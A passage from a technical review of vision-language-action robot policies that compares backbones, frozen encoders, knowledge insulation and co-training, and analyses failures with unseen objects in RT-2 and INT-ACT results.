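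The low correlation on SimplerEnv is partly due to noise. Each score is based on 96 rollouts, so chance can move it by several points. KosMos-2, the smallest model, ranks first because of one task, cube stacking, where it succeeded in seven of 24 attempts and no other converted VLM succeeded more than once. It averaged about 71% on the other three tasks, which would put it fifth. The evidence that size doesn't help is stronger on LIBERO, where each model had 500 rollouts and the two smallest led the rest by at least eight points.

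Tests on physical robots also give mixed results. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared PaliGemma 2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 as backbones and found that larger ones were not consistently better. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only the policy with PaliGemma 2 folded a shirt.

### Teaching the VLM about robots first

General question answering may be the wrong skill for a robot policy, but first training a VLM on skills that seem more relevant, such as pointing at objects or judging distances, did not help on CALVIN. Zhang and colleagues converted seven versions of Qwen2.5-VL trained on such skills into policies, and none beat the policy built from the unmodified model.

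| Extra training before conversion | Base model | Change in CALVIN score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at locations (RoboPoint) | 3B | −0.073 |
| Sizes, distances and positions (ViCA-332K) | 3B | −0.009 |
| Spatial questions about robot scenes (BridgeVQA) | 3B | −0.091 |
| Questions about robot actions (Robo2VLM) | 3B | −0.096 |
| Pointing, planning and tracing paths (RoboBrain 2) | 7B | −0.170 |
| Generating images, depth maps and object masks | 7B | −0.181 |
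| A mix of embodied and general questions | 7B | −0.079 |

The extra training did teach the skills. Training on Robo2VLM improved the model's results on that dataset's own test questions by 60%, but the resulting policy was no better. Most of the drops in policy scores show that the extra training brought no gain, but they are too small to show harm, since changing the learning rate alone moved the CALVIN score by up to 0.07.

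Other studies suggest that the content of the extra training matters. *Vlaser* (2025) also reports that gains on reasoning benchmarks may not carry over to the policy, but it found that annotations made directly on robot recordings speed up training and raise success. BridgeVQA did not help, although it also draws on robot recordings. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The model learned to write out intermediate descriptions before predicting actions. Descriptions of the goal, the plan or the reasoning slightly lowered a baseline success rate of 19.0% on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with several generalization tests. Descriptions of the gripper's next movement added 4.1 points, and predicted paths through the image added 4.8. BridgeVQA asks about the distance and size of objects, and the answers do not specify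 a movement.

CALVIN's single score may also hide a benefit. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) measured instruction following and task success separately on policies trained on 1,200 real episodes. Question-answering pretraining alone improved instruction following, but task success stayed negligible. The paper still presents its embodied-reasoning score as a reliable predictor of later success. Timing could also matter, because Zhang and colleagues finished the extra training before the policy learned any actions. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) instead mixed other data into the policy's own training, and found that the backbone's benchmark scores and the policy's generalization rose together.

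### Frozen vision encoders

Zhang and colleagues next tested which part of the VLM limits control. They froze either the vision encoder or the word embeddings (the table that converts each word of the instruction into numbers) and trained everything else. The last column repeats the results from random weights.

| Backbone and benchmark | All weights trained | Word embeddings frozen | Vision encoder frozen | No pretraining |
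|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, CALVIN | 3.506 | 3.485 | 0.495 | 1.129 |
| PaliGemma, SimplerEnv (%) | 55.3 | 52.3 | 13.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, CALVIN | 3.856 | 3.849 | 2.855 | 1.381 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SimplerEnv (%) | 48.0 | 46.9 | 24.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CALVIN | 4.057 | 3.874 | 2.823 | 1.769 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SimplerEnv (%) | 46.8 | 49.0 | 25.5 | 18.2 |

Freezing the vision encoder greatly reduced every model's performance, while freezing the word embeddings had little effect. With a frozen encoder, PaliGemma did worse on CALVIN than the same network without any pretraining. Raising the image resolution from 224 to 768 pixels slightly increased the performance drop from freezing the encoder.

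Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision, rather than language, is the bottleneck. The table supports the claim about vision better than the claim about language, because word embeddings are only the language model's input layer, and the researchers did not freeze the layers that process the instruction together with the image.

One possible reason for the drop is that VLMs are rarely trained on simulated images, so the vision encoder has to adapt to them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict the actions in BridgeV2, whose images are all real, in a question-answering format. They froze the vision encoder during this step in one version and trained it in the other. They then built a policy from each version and tested both in SimplerEnv.

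When the encoder was frozen during policy training, the unmodified VLM reached 27.6%. A VLM whose action training left out the encoder reached 28.0%, and one whose action training included it reached 45.7%. When the encoder kept learning during policy training, the same three VLMs reached 56.3%, 56.3% and 59.4%, so the gain from action training that included the encoder fell from 18.1 points to 3.1.

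The encoder improved without training on any simulated images, so adaptation to simulation cannot explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues infer that understanding and control need different visual features. They propose that VLM training and policy training change the features in the same direction at first and in different directions later, which would explain why pretraining is necessary but not sufficient. For example, an encoder that only has to help a model answer "a carrot on a plate" can discard the carrot's exact angle, which a robot needs in order to pick up the carrot.

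This account is plausible, but the encoder learned from BridgeV2's particular camera, table and arm as well as from actions. Training the encoder on the same images with a task that involves no actions would separate the two effects.

The wider study was also limited to simulation, with one camera and no information about the robot's body. SimplerEnv and LIBERO stay close to the training data, so only CALVIN's fourth scene is clearly out of distribution, and that scene differs from the training scenes mostly in color. Zhang and colleagues also report no CALVIN scores for the three training scenes, so readers cannot compute effective robustness.

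### A much larger backbone

The nine models range from 2 to 31 billion parameters, which may be too narrow a range to show an effect of scale. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the range to 552 billion with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They froze six VLMs completely and trained the same large action head on each, a 32-layer flow-matching transformer that also receives the robot's state.

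The policies were tested without retraining on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects and surroundings of LIBERO tasks. The policy with the largest backbone averaged 45.1%. The others showed no trend with backbone size, averaging 23.3% and 29.3% for the two 2B models, 31.3% for the 8B model, and 22.8% and 30.1% for the two 32B models. On LIBERO's unaltered Goal suite, the largest backbone scored 96.8% and the best 32B model 95.2%. When the surroundings changed, they scored 47.8% and 19.2%. Because the two policies do almost equally well under familiar conditions, this wide gap suggests a gain in robustness rather than in general competence.

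In simulated kitchens not seen in training, the policy with the largest backbone reached a 54.9% success rate after 100 demonstrations per task, while the others reached 43% to 46%. It also needed fewer demonstrations, reaching 87.8% on the Goal suite with 10 per task, compared with 85.6% for a 2B model with 50.

Yu and colleagues also had a physical two-armed robot plug in a phone charger. From familiar positions, the 552B policy succeeded in nine of ten attempts and the 2B policy in four. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip, the 552B policy succeeded in eight of 15 attempts and the 2B policy in five. A third policy used the smaller VLM from π0.5, a successor of π0, which had already been trained on large amounts of robot data. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts from familiar positions and seven of 15 after the objects were moved. A small VLM trained on robot data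 therefore provided much of the same improvement over the 2B policy as the 552B model.

These results are the best evidence so far that a stronger VLM can help, but they depend on one very large model. That model also differs from the others in developer and architecture, and it uses 568 tokens per observation instead of 212, so its advantage may not come from size alone. The results also limit what one can conclude from the freezing table, because frozen 2B backbones averaged about 91% on LIBERO with this larger action head. How much a policy loses from a frozen encoder probably depends on the size of the trainable network on top of it.

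### Scoring a VLM by its fit to robot motion

Testing backbones this way means training a policy on each one. Burns and colleagues had found a shortcut for image encoders, a segmentation score that needs no robot data. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, proposed a score for VLMs and other robot models that compares their features with recorded robot motion. They reason that if two situations call for similar movements, a model useful for control should represent them similarly, even when they look different. The calculation has four steps:

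1. From each of several thousand robot recordings, such as those in DROID, they take one random camera frame and the instruction. They run both through the model and average the resulting features into one vector.
2. They take the gripper's recorded positions, orientations and opening over the next $h$ steps.
3. For each recording $i$, they find the $k = 10$ others with the most similar features, $\mathcal{N}_{\text{sensory}}(i)$, and the ten with the most similar movements, $\mathcal{N}_{\text{motor}}(i)$. The comparison of movements allows for differences in speed.
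4. They measure how far the two sets overlap, averaged over all $N$ recordings:

$$m = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\mathcal{N}_{\text{sensory}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_{\text{motor}}(i)\big|$$

If three of the ten neighbors match, a recording contributes 0.3. The published score, S², is a normalized version that also accounts for how similar the features are. It requires no training.

Before any robot training, Xie and colleagues computed S² for eight of the nine VLMs in Zhang and colleagues' study, all but the 30B model. They then compared S² with the finished policies' success on SimplerEnv. The table includes their other comparisons.

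| Models | Number | When scored | Success measured on | Correlation with S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified VLMs | 8 | before robot training | SimplerEnv | +0.681 |
| Frozen image encoders | 14 | before policy training | 21 simulated tasks, very few demonstrations | +0.677 |
| Finished VLAs | 12 | after training | SimplerEnv | +0.717 |
| World-action models | 6 | after training | RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed simulator | +0.718 |
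| Policies on physical robots | 5 | after training | 40 pick-and-place tasks | +0.831 |

S² looks far better than question-answering scores, which correlated with success at only −0.154 across the eight VLMs, but the evidence is thin. With eight models, a 95% interval around S²'s correlation of +0.681 runs from just below zero to about 0.94. That correlation also comes from scoring three steps of movement, while seven is the default in most of the paper's other tests. At seven steps, the S² values that Xie and colleagues list for the same VLMs correlate with success at only about +0.39. For the physical robots, the correlation of +0.831 comes from a 110-step horizon that they label exploratory, and the seven-step horizon they had specified in advance gives +0.429. They also did not compare the VLMs' scores with results on CALVIN, where question answering predicted success well.

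The test on image encoders covers more models, and its result is easier to apply. The correlation was strong when policies learned from one to five demonstrations per task, but it fell to +0.236 with the most demonstrations. More robot data apparently let the policies make up for weaker features, so the score should help most when demonstrations are scarce.

Xie and colleagues also used S² to examine the effect of freezing the vision encoder. They trained two policies from Qwen2.5-VL-3B with Zhang and colleagues' recipe, one with the encoder frozen and one fully trained. The policy with the frozen encoder had a 41% lower S² and a 40% lower success rate. At seven steps, S² was 0.0188 for the unmodified VLM, 0.0245 for the fully trained policy and 0.0144 for the policy with the frozen encoder. They interpret the gap as freezing blocking an improvement, but training on robot actions around a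 fixed encoder also seems to have left the model's features less aligned with motion than before robot training.

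## What training on robot actions does to the pretrained model

Policies with a frozen vision encoder did badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so at least part of the backbone has to change while a policy learns to act. But robot recordings contain few objects, rooms and phrasings, and training the backbone on them can overwrite the broad knowledge from the web that made it worth using. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*.

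### What the backbone forgets

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on robot data and tested it on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. The model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random answers would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, but it may still have been able to recognize the objects. Mixing in an equal amount of image-question data during training did not prevent the drop.

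Training on robot actions erodes some kinds of knowledge more than others. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with the vision-language model it started from and found the largest declines on traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather. Only knowledge of colors held up. The paper suggests that colors survive because robot recordings implicitly contain them and they help with control, while signs rarely appear in the recordings.

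Action training also alters the image features. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, ran CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, through the vision encoders of OpenVLA and π0. The features formed distinct groups for the ten classes before action training, but the groups blurred together after direct fine-tuning on robot data. *MAPS* (2025) describes a similar earlier result, in which depth maps computed from one of OpenVLA's vision encoders had lost most of their detail.

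A policy can perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions even when its features still contain useful information. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) studied VLAs that learn new tasks one after another. Training mostly changed the action expert and the layers that combine images with text, while the vision encoder changed comparatively little. In unfamiliar conditions, the features still held information useful for planning, but their arrangement had shifted, so an output layer trained on familiar conditions could not use that information. These models had already been trained on robot data, which may explain why their vision encoders were more stable than OpenVLA's.

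### How gradients from a new action head reach the backbone

In π0, the action expert gets its information about the scene through attention. The backbone computes a *key* and a *value* for each image patch and word. The action expert compares its own *queries* with the keys to decide how much of each value to use. If $K_b$ and $V_b$ are the backbone's keys and values and $\theta_b$ its weights, the flow-matching loss changes those weights through the chain rule:

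$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{flow}}}{\partial \theta_b} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{flow}}}{\partial (K_b, V_b)} \cdot \frac{\partial (K_b, V_b)}{\partial \theta_b}$$

The first factor depends on the action expert, whose weights start out random, so early in training the backbone changes to suit an action expert that cannot yet produce sensible movements. This loss does not reward the backbone for keeping abilities it learned in pretraining, such as telling a spoon from a fork.

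In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute π0's tendency to ignore instructions to this interference. When they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead. They also tested Transfusion, a design in which the backbone's own weights generate the actions and only small projection layers are new. It followed instructions better than π0. This is consistent with random weights causing the damage, but the two designs also differ in other ways.

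*APT* (2026) addresses the action expert's random initialization by training the expert to predict movements before adding language. This order improved generalization in almost all settings tested, which covered two common ways of connecting a VLM to an action expert.

### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues leave the action expert untrained at the start but block its gradients. Their method, *knowledge insulation*, makes three changes to π0:

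1. The backbone learns to predict actions as discrete tokens. A tokenizer called FAST converts each action dimension into frequencies, rounds them and compresses the result, so a smooth movement takes few tokens.
2. The action expert learns continuous actions by flow matching, as in π0, but its gradients stop before they reach the backbone.
3. The training data also includes image captions, visual questions, bounding boxes and robot planning.

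The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{j} M_j \log p_\theta(y_{j+1} \mid y_{1:j}) + \alpha\, M^{\text{act}} \lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \epsilon)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the sequence of input and output tokens, including words and discrete actions. $M_j$ selects the tokens that the backbone should predict, and $M^{\text{act}}$ sets the second term to zero for examples without robot actions, such as captions.

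The attention layers implement the second change. With subscript $b$ for the backbone's tokens, $a$ for the action expert's tokens and $B$ for a mask that hides some tokens from others, the attention weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix} P_{bb} & 0 \\ P_{ab} & P_{aa} \end{pmatrix} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\begin{pmatrix} Q_b K_b^\top & 0 \\ Q_a\, \mathrm{sg}(K_b)^\top & Q_a K_a^\top \end{pmatrix} + B\right)$$

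and the layer's outputs are

$$E_b = P_{bb} V_b, \qquad E_a = P_{ab}\, \mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa} V_a$$

The zero in the top row means that the backbone receives nothing from the action expert. The *stop-gradient* operator $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its input unchanged, but training treats the result as a constant. The action expert therefore receives the same features as in π0, but the flow loss does not affect $\theta_b$. The two loss terms now train separate weights, so they need no balancing, and Driess and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$.

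The mask also hides the discrete action tokens from the action expert, which could otherwise copy the correct actions from them during training. At run time the robot generates actions with only the action expert, so it avoids slow token-by-token generation.

Blocking gradients makes sense only if the backbone has another way to learn about actions. Without training on discrete action tokens, its features would contain no more information about movement than an ordinary VLM's. When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone altogether, the policy never succeeded at folding shirts.

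On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated policy to reach similar performance. Insulation adds about 20% to the computation during training, which offsets little of that saving. π0-FAST, which outputs only discrete action tokens, trained just as quickly, which suggests the speed comes from the tokens rather than the stop-gradient. But π0-FAST takes about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, and it took twice as long to clear the table.

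The evidence on language is more complicated. When the robot had to put named items into a drawer in a kitchen that was not in the training data, the insulated policy performed best, while π0 and a version without the stop-gradient often failed to follow the instruction. In table clearing, however, the version without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well when it was also trained on the web data. Co-training and insulation therefore seem to protect the backbone in partly overlapping ways. Co-training was particularly important for choosing the right object when the robot had to move unfamiliar objects from a counter into an open drawer.

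The gains are smaller on public benchmarks. On real-robot tasks using DROID's equipment, the insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO's long tasks, the insulated policy reached 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for Kim and colleagues' version of OpenVLA. Driess and colleagues say their policy still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because the scene alone often predicts the right action in the training data.

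### Freezing one copy and training another

Grover and colleagues keep the old features by using two vision encoders, one frozen and one trainable, and passing both sets of features to the rest of the model:

$$z_t = [\phi_{\text{frozen}}(o_t) \,\Vert\, \phi_{\text{train}}(o_t)]$$

Freezing one vision encoder and training another is compatible with the finding that a policy does badly when its only encoder is frozen. The frozen encoder still recognizes a wide range of objects, and the trainable one can learn details that matter for grasping, such as an object's exact angle. OpenVLA already has two vision encoders, so one of them was frozen. π0 has only one, so it was duplicated.

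Grover and colleagues also changed how the model writes actions. They write each number in ordinary characters, so a movement of 0.0312 becomes the text "0.0312". OpenVLA instead uses rare language tokens as names for its action bins, so training has to overwrite what those tokens meant. In π0, the text format replaced the flow-matching head. Each training batch is half robot data and half image-text data, which includes captions, general questions, spatial reasoning and pointing at locations. The model can then answer questions and output actions in the same format.

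The policies were trained on the data behind RT-1, an earlier robot policy, and tested on four simulated tasks in SimplerEnv. One test removed the background from the images, and another varied backgrounds, table textures, lighting, distractors and camera positions. GPT-4 also reworded the instructions, for example "grasp the can" for "pick can". The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns are for picking up a can.

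| Policy | Familiar scenes | Background removed | Varied scenes | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 35.0 | 55.5 | 52.4 | 36.7 | 12.1 |
| OpenVLA, strings and co-training | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 62.5 |
| OpenVLA, all three changes | 78.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 | 84.5 |
| π0, trained on reworded instructions | 62.6 | 57.3 | 53.2 | 84.3 | 42.2 |
| π0, all three changes | 69.2 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 83.4 | 55.4 |

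The three changes clearly improve the policies, but the table is weak evidence that they improve visual robustness. The original OpenVLA did better in altered scenes than in familiar ones, so forgetting visual knowledge can't be the main reason for its low score. The modified π0 gained 6.6 points in familiar scenes, 3.9 with the background removed and 6.7 in varied scenes, which looks like a general improvement. The frozen encoder added 3.5 points to OpenVLA in varied scenes and almost nothing elsewhere. Strings and co-training account for most of the gain and work best together. Either one alone brought OpenVLA to about 50% in familiar scenes.

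The evidence for language is better. The two versions of π0 succeeded equally often with the original instruction for the can task. When the wording changed, the modified version's success rate was 13 percentage points higher, even though only the unmodified version had trained on varied wordings. On a second task, moving one object near another, changing the wording lowered both versions' success rates by about 20 points.

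Grover and colleagues also trained the policies on BridgeV2 and ran 25 rollouts of each of 12 tasks on a physical arm. Their method raised the average success rate from 11% to 25% for OpenVLA and from 9% to 30% for π0. The unmodified policies often reached for the nearest object instead of the one they were told to pick. The method also increased π0's time per prediction from 0.73 to 1.70 seconds on old graphics cards.

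TwinBrainVLA pairs a frozen copy of the whole VLM, not only its vision encoder, with a trainable copy. The trainable copy receives the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. At every layer, it can also attend to the frozen copy's keys and values, and a stop-gradient keeps training from changing the frozen copy. To test whether freezing itself helps, Yu, Lian and colleagues also trained a version with neither copy frozen. With Qwen3-VL-4B, success on four SimplerEnv tasks was 64.5% with one copy frozen and 58.8% with neither frozen. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it was 58.4% with one frozen and 49.0% with neither. Both versions have the same architecture, so the gain can't come from extra parameters.

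In a test on a physical arm, with policies trained to move a red block into a box, TwinBrainVLA succeeded in 28 of 30 rollouts and a policy with a single VLM succeeded in 22. When the block was another color, they succeeded in 15 and 9. TwinBrainVLA led by 6 rollouts in both cases, so here too the method helped about as much in familiar conditions as in unfamiliar ones. Running two VLMs also takes more compute than running one. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) avoids the extra compute by merging the parameters of trained models, with no further training.

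### Freezing, insulation and co-training under shift

*VLAFlow* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic comparison. It attached the same action expert to Qwen3-VL-4B in every version and pretrained each version on about 5,000 hours of robot data. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, every version scored at least 97% there and was then tested on LIBERO-Plus without further training. In the table, the backbone was either frozen during robot pretraining, trained with the action loss alone, or trained with the action loss while also learning to describe the robot's movements in words.

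| LIBERO-Plus success (%) | Frozen backbone | Action loss only | Action loss and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 42.3 | 42.0 | 46.2 |
| Robot's starting pose | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| Instruction wording | 86.6 | 75.4 | 84.6 |
| Lighting | 94.7 | 91.5 | 93.4 |
| Background | 96.3 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Sensor noise | 81.9 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| Object layout | 78.0 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| Total | 74.9 | 68.8 | 72.3 |

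Freezing the backbone helped most with noisy images and reworded instructions, where the policy depends on what the VLM already knew. Training the backbone on actions helped when the objects moved. The descriptions recovered most of the lost language ability but almost none of the resistance to noise. Without any robot pretraining, the total was 59.9%, so robot data helped overall even when it overwrote some of the backbone's knowledge. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On SimplerEnv's four BridgeV2-style tasks, the frozen-backbone policy reached 54.4% and the policy trained on the action loss alone reached 65.9%.

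A frozen backbone can also work well in other designs. *LeanWAM* (2026), a policy that uses a frozen video model alongside a VLM, reached 84.6% success on LIBERO-Plus. Success fell to 79.6% when the video model was also fine-tuned, although its features became easier to decode on familiar data.

Xia and colleagues also compared the version that learns movement descriptions with and without a stop-gradient, and concluded that leaving it out suited their main experiments better. This seems to contradict Driess and colleagues, whose backbone learned from FAST tokens and a wide range of web data. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, the backbone's only other training signal came from templated descriptions of the robot's movements, with no general image-text data. The value of insulating the backbone may therefore depend on the quality of the other training signals.

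An experiment on a physical two-armed robot fits this explanation. In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with insulation, one with *subtask training*, one with both and one with neither. In subtask training, the backbone learns to write out the next step, such as "pick up plate". All four also learned FAST tokens. On two tasks absent from the training data, the policy with both methods succeeded in 12 of 50 rollouts, compared with five with insulation alone, six with subtask training alone and four with neither. The numbers are small, but insulation helped noticeably only when the backbone also learned from text. These policies started from π0.5, whose action expert was already trained, so the experiment doesn't test whether insulation protects the backbone from an action expert with random weights.

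*LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adopted insulation for a laboratory robot because the flow loss had made the VLM's features less reliable, but the paper gives no figures for that effect. The final model in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* instead lets gradients from action generation update the backbone.

Co-training has more consistent support. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, the policy trained without it generalized worst to shifted conditions and unseen tasks. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that adding image-text data clearly improved results on some manipulation benchmarks but left success rates almost unchanged on LIBERO and on SimplerEnv's BridgeV2-style tasks. To do well on those tasks, a policy may not need the knowledge that co-training preserves.

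## Unseen objects: finding the right one and handling it

Keeping the backbone's knowledge intact only helps if the policy uses it when it acts. Objects that appear in no robot recording are a good test of this, because the policy has to recognize them using what it learned from web data, then handle them with movements it learned from robot data. A success rate alone doesn't show whether recognition or handling failed.

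### What RT-2 took from the web

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned two of Google's VLMs, PaLI-X (5 or 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion), into policies. They wrote each action as a string of eight integers, seven for the movement, as in OpenVLA, and one for whether to end the rollout. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, but PaLM-E did not, so they replaced its 256 rarest tokens with action tokens. At run time, the model could output only valid action tokens.

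The demonstrations came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months and covered seven skills, such as picking up an object, moving it near another or opening a drawer. Brohan and colleagues mixed them with the VLMs' original web data, an early form of co-training that they called *co-fine-tuning*. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E.

They compared the result with four other policies trained on the same robot data. RT-1, the main baseline, has 35 million parameters and no VLM. MOO uses a VLM only to mark the object named in the instruction with a colored pixel. The other two use fine-tuned versions of the visual encoders R3M and VC-1. The table gives success rates in percent on physical robots. The last column is an average that also includes tests with new backgrounds and new surroundings.

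| Policy | Familiar tasks | Unseen objects, easy | Unseen objects, hard | All unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 45 | 32 | 14 | 12 |
| VC-1 | 63 | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| MOO | 75 | 58 | 48 | 35 |
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 | 43 | 32 |
| RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55B) | 91 | 70 | 62 | 62 |
| RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12B) | 93 | 84 | 76 | 62 |

RT-1 and RT-2 were equally good at familiar tasks, so RT-2's lead of about 30 points on unfamiliar ones is almost entirely effective robustness. Robot policies being compared are rarely this evenly matched on familiar tasks. The easy objects included bananas and pears, and the hard ones included a chew toy, an egg separator and other things that are unusual or awkward to grip.

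RT-2 is also hundreds of times larger than RT-1, so Brohan and colleagues tested the 5B version of PaLI-X without its pretrained weights. It succeeded with 0% of the easy unseen objects and 10% of the hard ones, compared with 24% and 38% when it was fine-tuned from the pretrained weights on robot data alone. Pretraining clearly helped the large network, but without it the network did much worse than RT-1, so the gap is probably larger than what pretraining adds over a well-chosen small policy.

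Co-fine-tuning raised the 5B model's success with easy objects from 24% to 60% but left its success with hard ones at 38%. Averaged over all unseen conditions, it raised success by only two percentage points at 5B and by 11 at 55B. The easy set has ten instructions, each run at most five times, so the jump to 60% is based on at most 50 rollouts. There is also reason for caution about PaLM-E's scores, because its original training data included robot images for planning questions, some of them similar to the test scenes, though without motor commands.

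The symbol tests are better evidence that knowledge came from the web. Cards with numbers, letters or pictures lay on the table, and the robot received instructions such as "move coke can near 3". The robot data included many examples of moving one object to another, but no such symbols. RT-2 with PaLI-X succeeded in 82% of these trials, RT-2 with PaLM-E in 36%, RT-1 in 16% and VC-1 in 11%. Each model ran ten instructions five times, and the four took turns under identical conditions. On instructions that required reasoning, such as moving an apple to the cup of the same color, the two versions of RT-2 succeeded in 46% and 43% of trials, and RT-1 in 16%.

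Brohan and colleagues reported that web data gave RT-2 no new physical motions. The model used its existing skills on new things, but it did poorly at gripping objects by a particular part, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. They attributed this to too little variety of skills in the robot data. In a separate set-up, whose training data contained only a few blocks, a smaller RT-2 pushed objects around a table. It moved to the correct object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the edge. It also pushed a banana far from its center of mass and could not control it.

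### Fifty tasks and three measures

The pen and the banana are anecdotes, but Fang and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure happens, using a suite of 50 simulated tasks called INT-ACT. Four are the original BridgeV2-style tasks in SimplerEnv: put a carrot on a plate, put a spoon on a towel, stack a cube and put an eggplant in a basket. The others change the objects, the wording of the instructions or the clutter in the scene. Each policy attempted every task from 24 starting arrangements with three random seeds, for 72 rollouts per task and 3,600 per policy.

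Each rollout was scored on whether the robot finished the task, whether it grasped the correct object, and whether the gripper came within 5 cm of that object. The last measure was used for the intention rate.

The tested policies include two versions of π0. One starts from the weights Physical Intelligence released, which Fang and colleagues fine-tuned on BridgeV2. The other starts from the VLM PaliGemma, and its only robot training data is BridgeV2. SpatialVLA outputs actions as tokens and comes already fine-tuned on BridgeV2. Magma, a similar model, was trained on both vision-language and robot data. Octo has no VLM.

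| Policy | Intention (%) | Grasp (%) | Success (%) | Success on the four original tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 | 47.6 |
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 | 68.1 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 | 39.6 |
| Octo Base | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 | 8.3 |

Fang and colleagues call the drop from the first column to the third the *intention-action gap*. They conclude that the VLM gives a policy intentions that generalize, but that carrying them out remains hard, especially under distribution shift.

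SpatialVLA is an exception to the first half of that conclusion. When the robot had to put the familiar carrot on a keyboard, its gripper came near the carrot in only 21% of rollouts, compared with 100% when the target was a plate. When both objects were new, SpatialVLA's intention rate was 17.7%. Its results come in steps of 1/24, which suggests that the three seeds produced identical rollouts and each task effectively had only 24 rollouts.

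### How much of the gap is there before any shift

On the four original tasks, the fine-tuned π0 reached the right object in 99.0% of rollouts and succeeded in 47.6%, a gap of 51 points. The gap over the whole suite was 54 points, so unfamiliar conditions do not explain most of it.

Conditional rates make the comparison fairer, since a policy that reaches fewer objects has fewer chances to fail afterwards. After reaching the right object, the fine-tuned π0 failed in 52% of rollouts on the original tasks and 64% over the whole suite. For the version trained only on BridgeV2, the rates were 32% and 45%. Shift raised the failure rate by 12 or 13 percentage points in both cases, a real effect but smaller than the name of the gap suggests. Fang and colleagues also chose each π0 version's best checkpoint by its score on the original tasks, which may slightly inflate those scores and exaggerate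 the drop.

The table below uses the same arithmetic to show at which stage the fine-tuned π0's rollouts fail. It assumes that every grasp follows a reach and every success follows a grasp.

| Tasks | Reached the right object (%) | Of those, grasped it (%) | Of those, finished the task (%) | Overall success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four original tasks | 99.0 | 79 | 61 | 47.6 |
| New object to pick up | 93.8 | 68 | 77 | 49.3 |
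| New object to put it on | 100 | 66 | 37 | 24.4 |
| Both objects new | 84.7 | 67 | 38 | 21.5 |
| Familiar objects in a new pairing | 93.4 | 65 | 65 | 39.6 |

New objects to pick up did not lower success overall. These tasks replaced the carrot that goes on the plate with a can of Coke, a can of Pepsi, a box of orange juice or a nut, so the carrot is the baseline. The fine-tuned π0 succeeded 36% of the time with the carrot, 31% with the orange juice, 44% with the Pepsi, 49% with the nut and 74% with the Coke. It succeeded about twice as often with the Coke can as with the carrot, even though BridgeV2 contains carrots and no Coke cans. Fang and colleagues remark that grasping and success depend more on which object is used than on whether it is new.

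The large losses came when the object underneath was new. With the carrot, the fine-tuned π0's success fell from 36% on a plate to 25% on a keyboard, 19% on a wheel and 11% on a ramekin (a small baking dish), although the gripper reached the carrot every time. The version trained only on BridgeV2 succeeded more often with the ramekin (64%) than with the plate (54%), so the drop is not simply because a ramekin is a harder place to put a carrot.

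These may not be execution failures. The intention rate only checks whether the gripper approaches the object to be picked up, so none of the three measures shows whether the policy recognized where the object should go. A robot that lifts the carrot but carries it somewhere other than the wheel may have failed to find the wheel. A second intention rate, for the target, would distinguish this from a clumsy release or small errors that grow during the rollout.

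### When only the words or the clutter change

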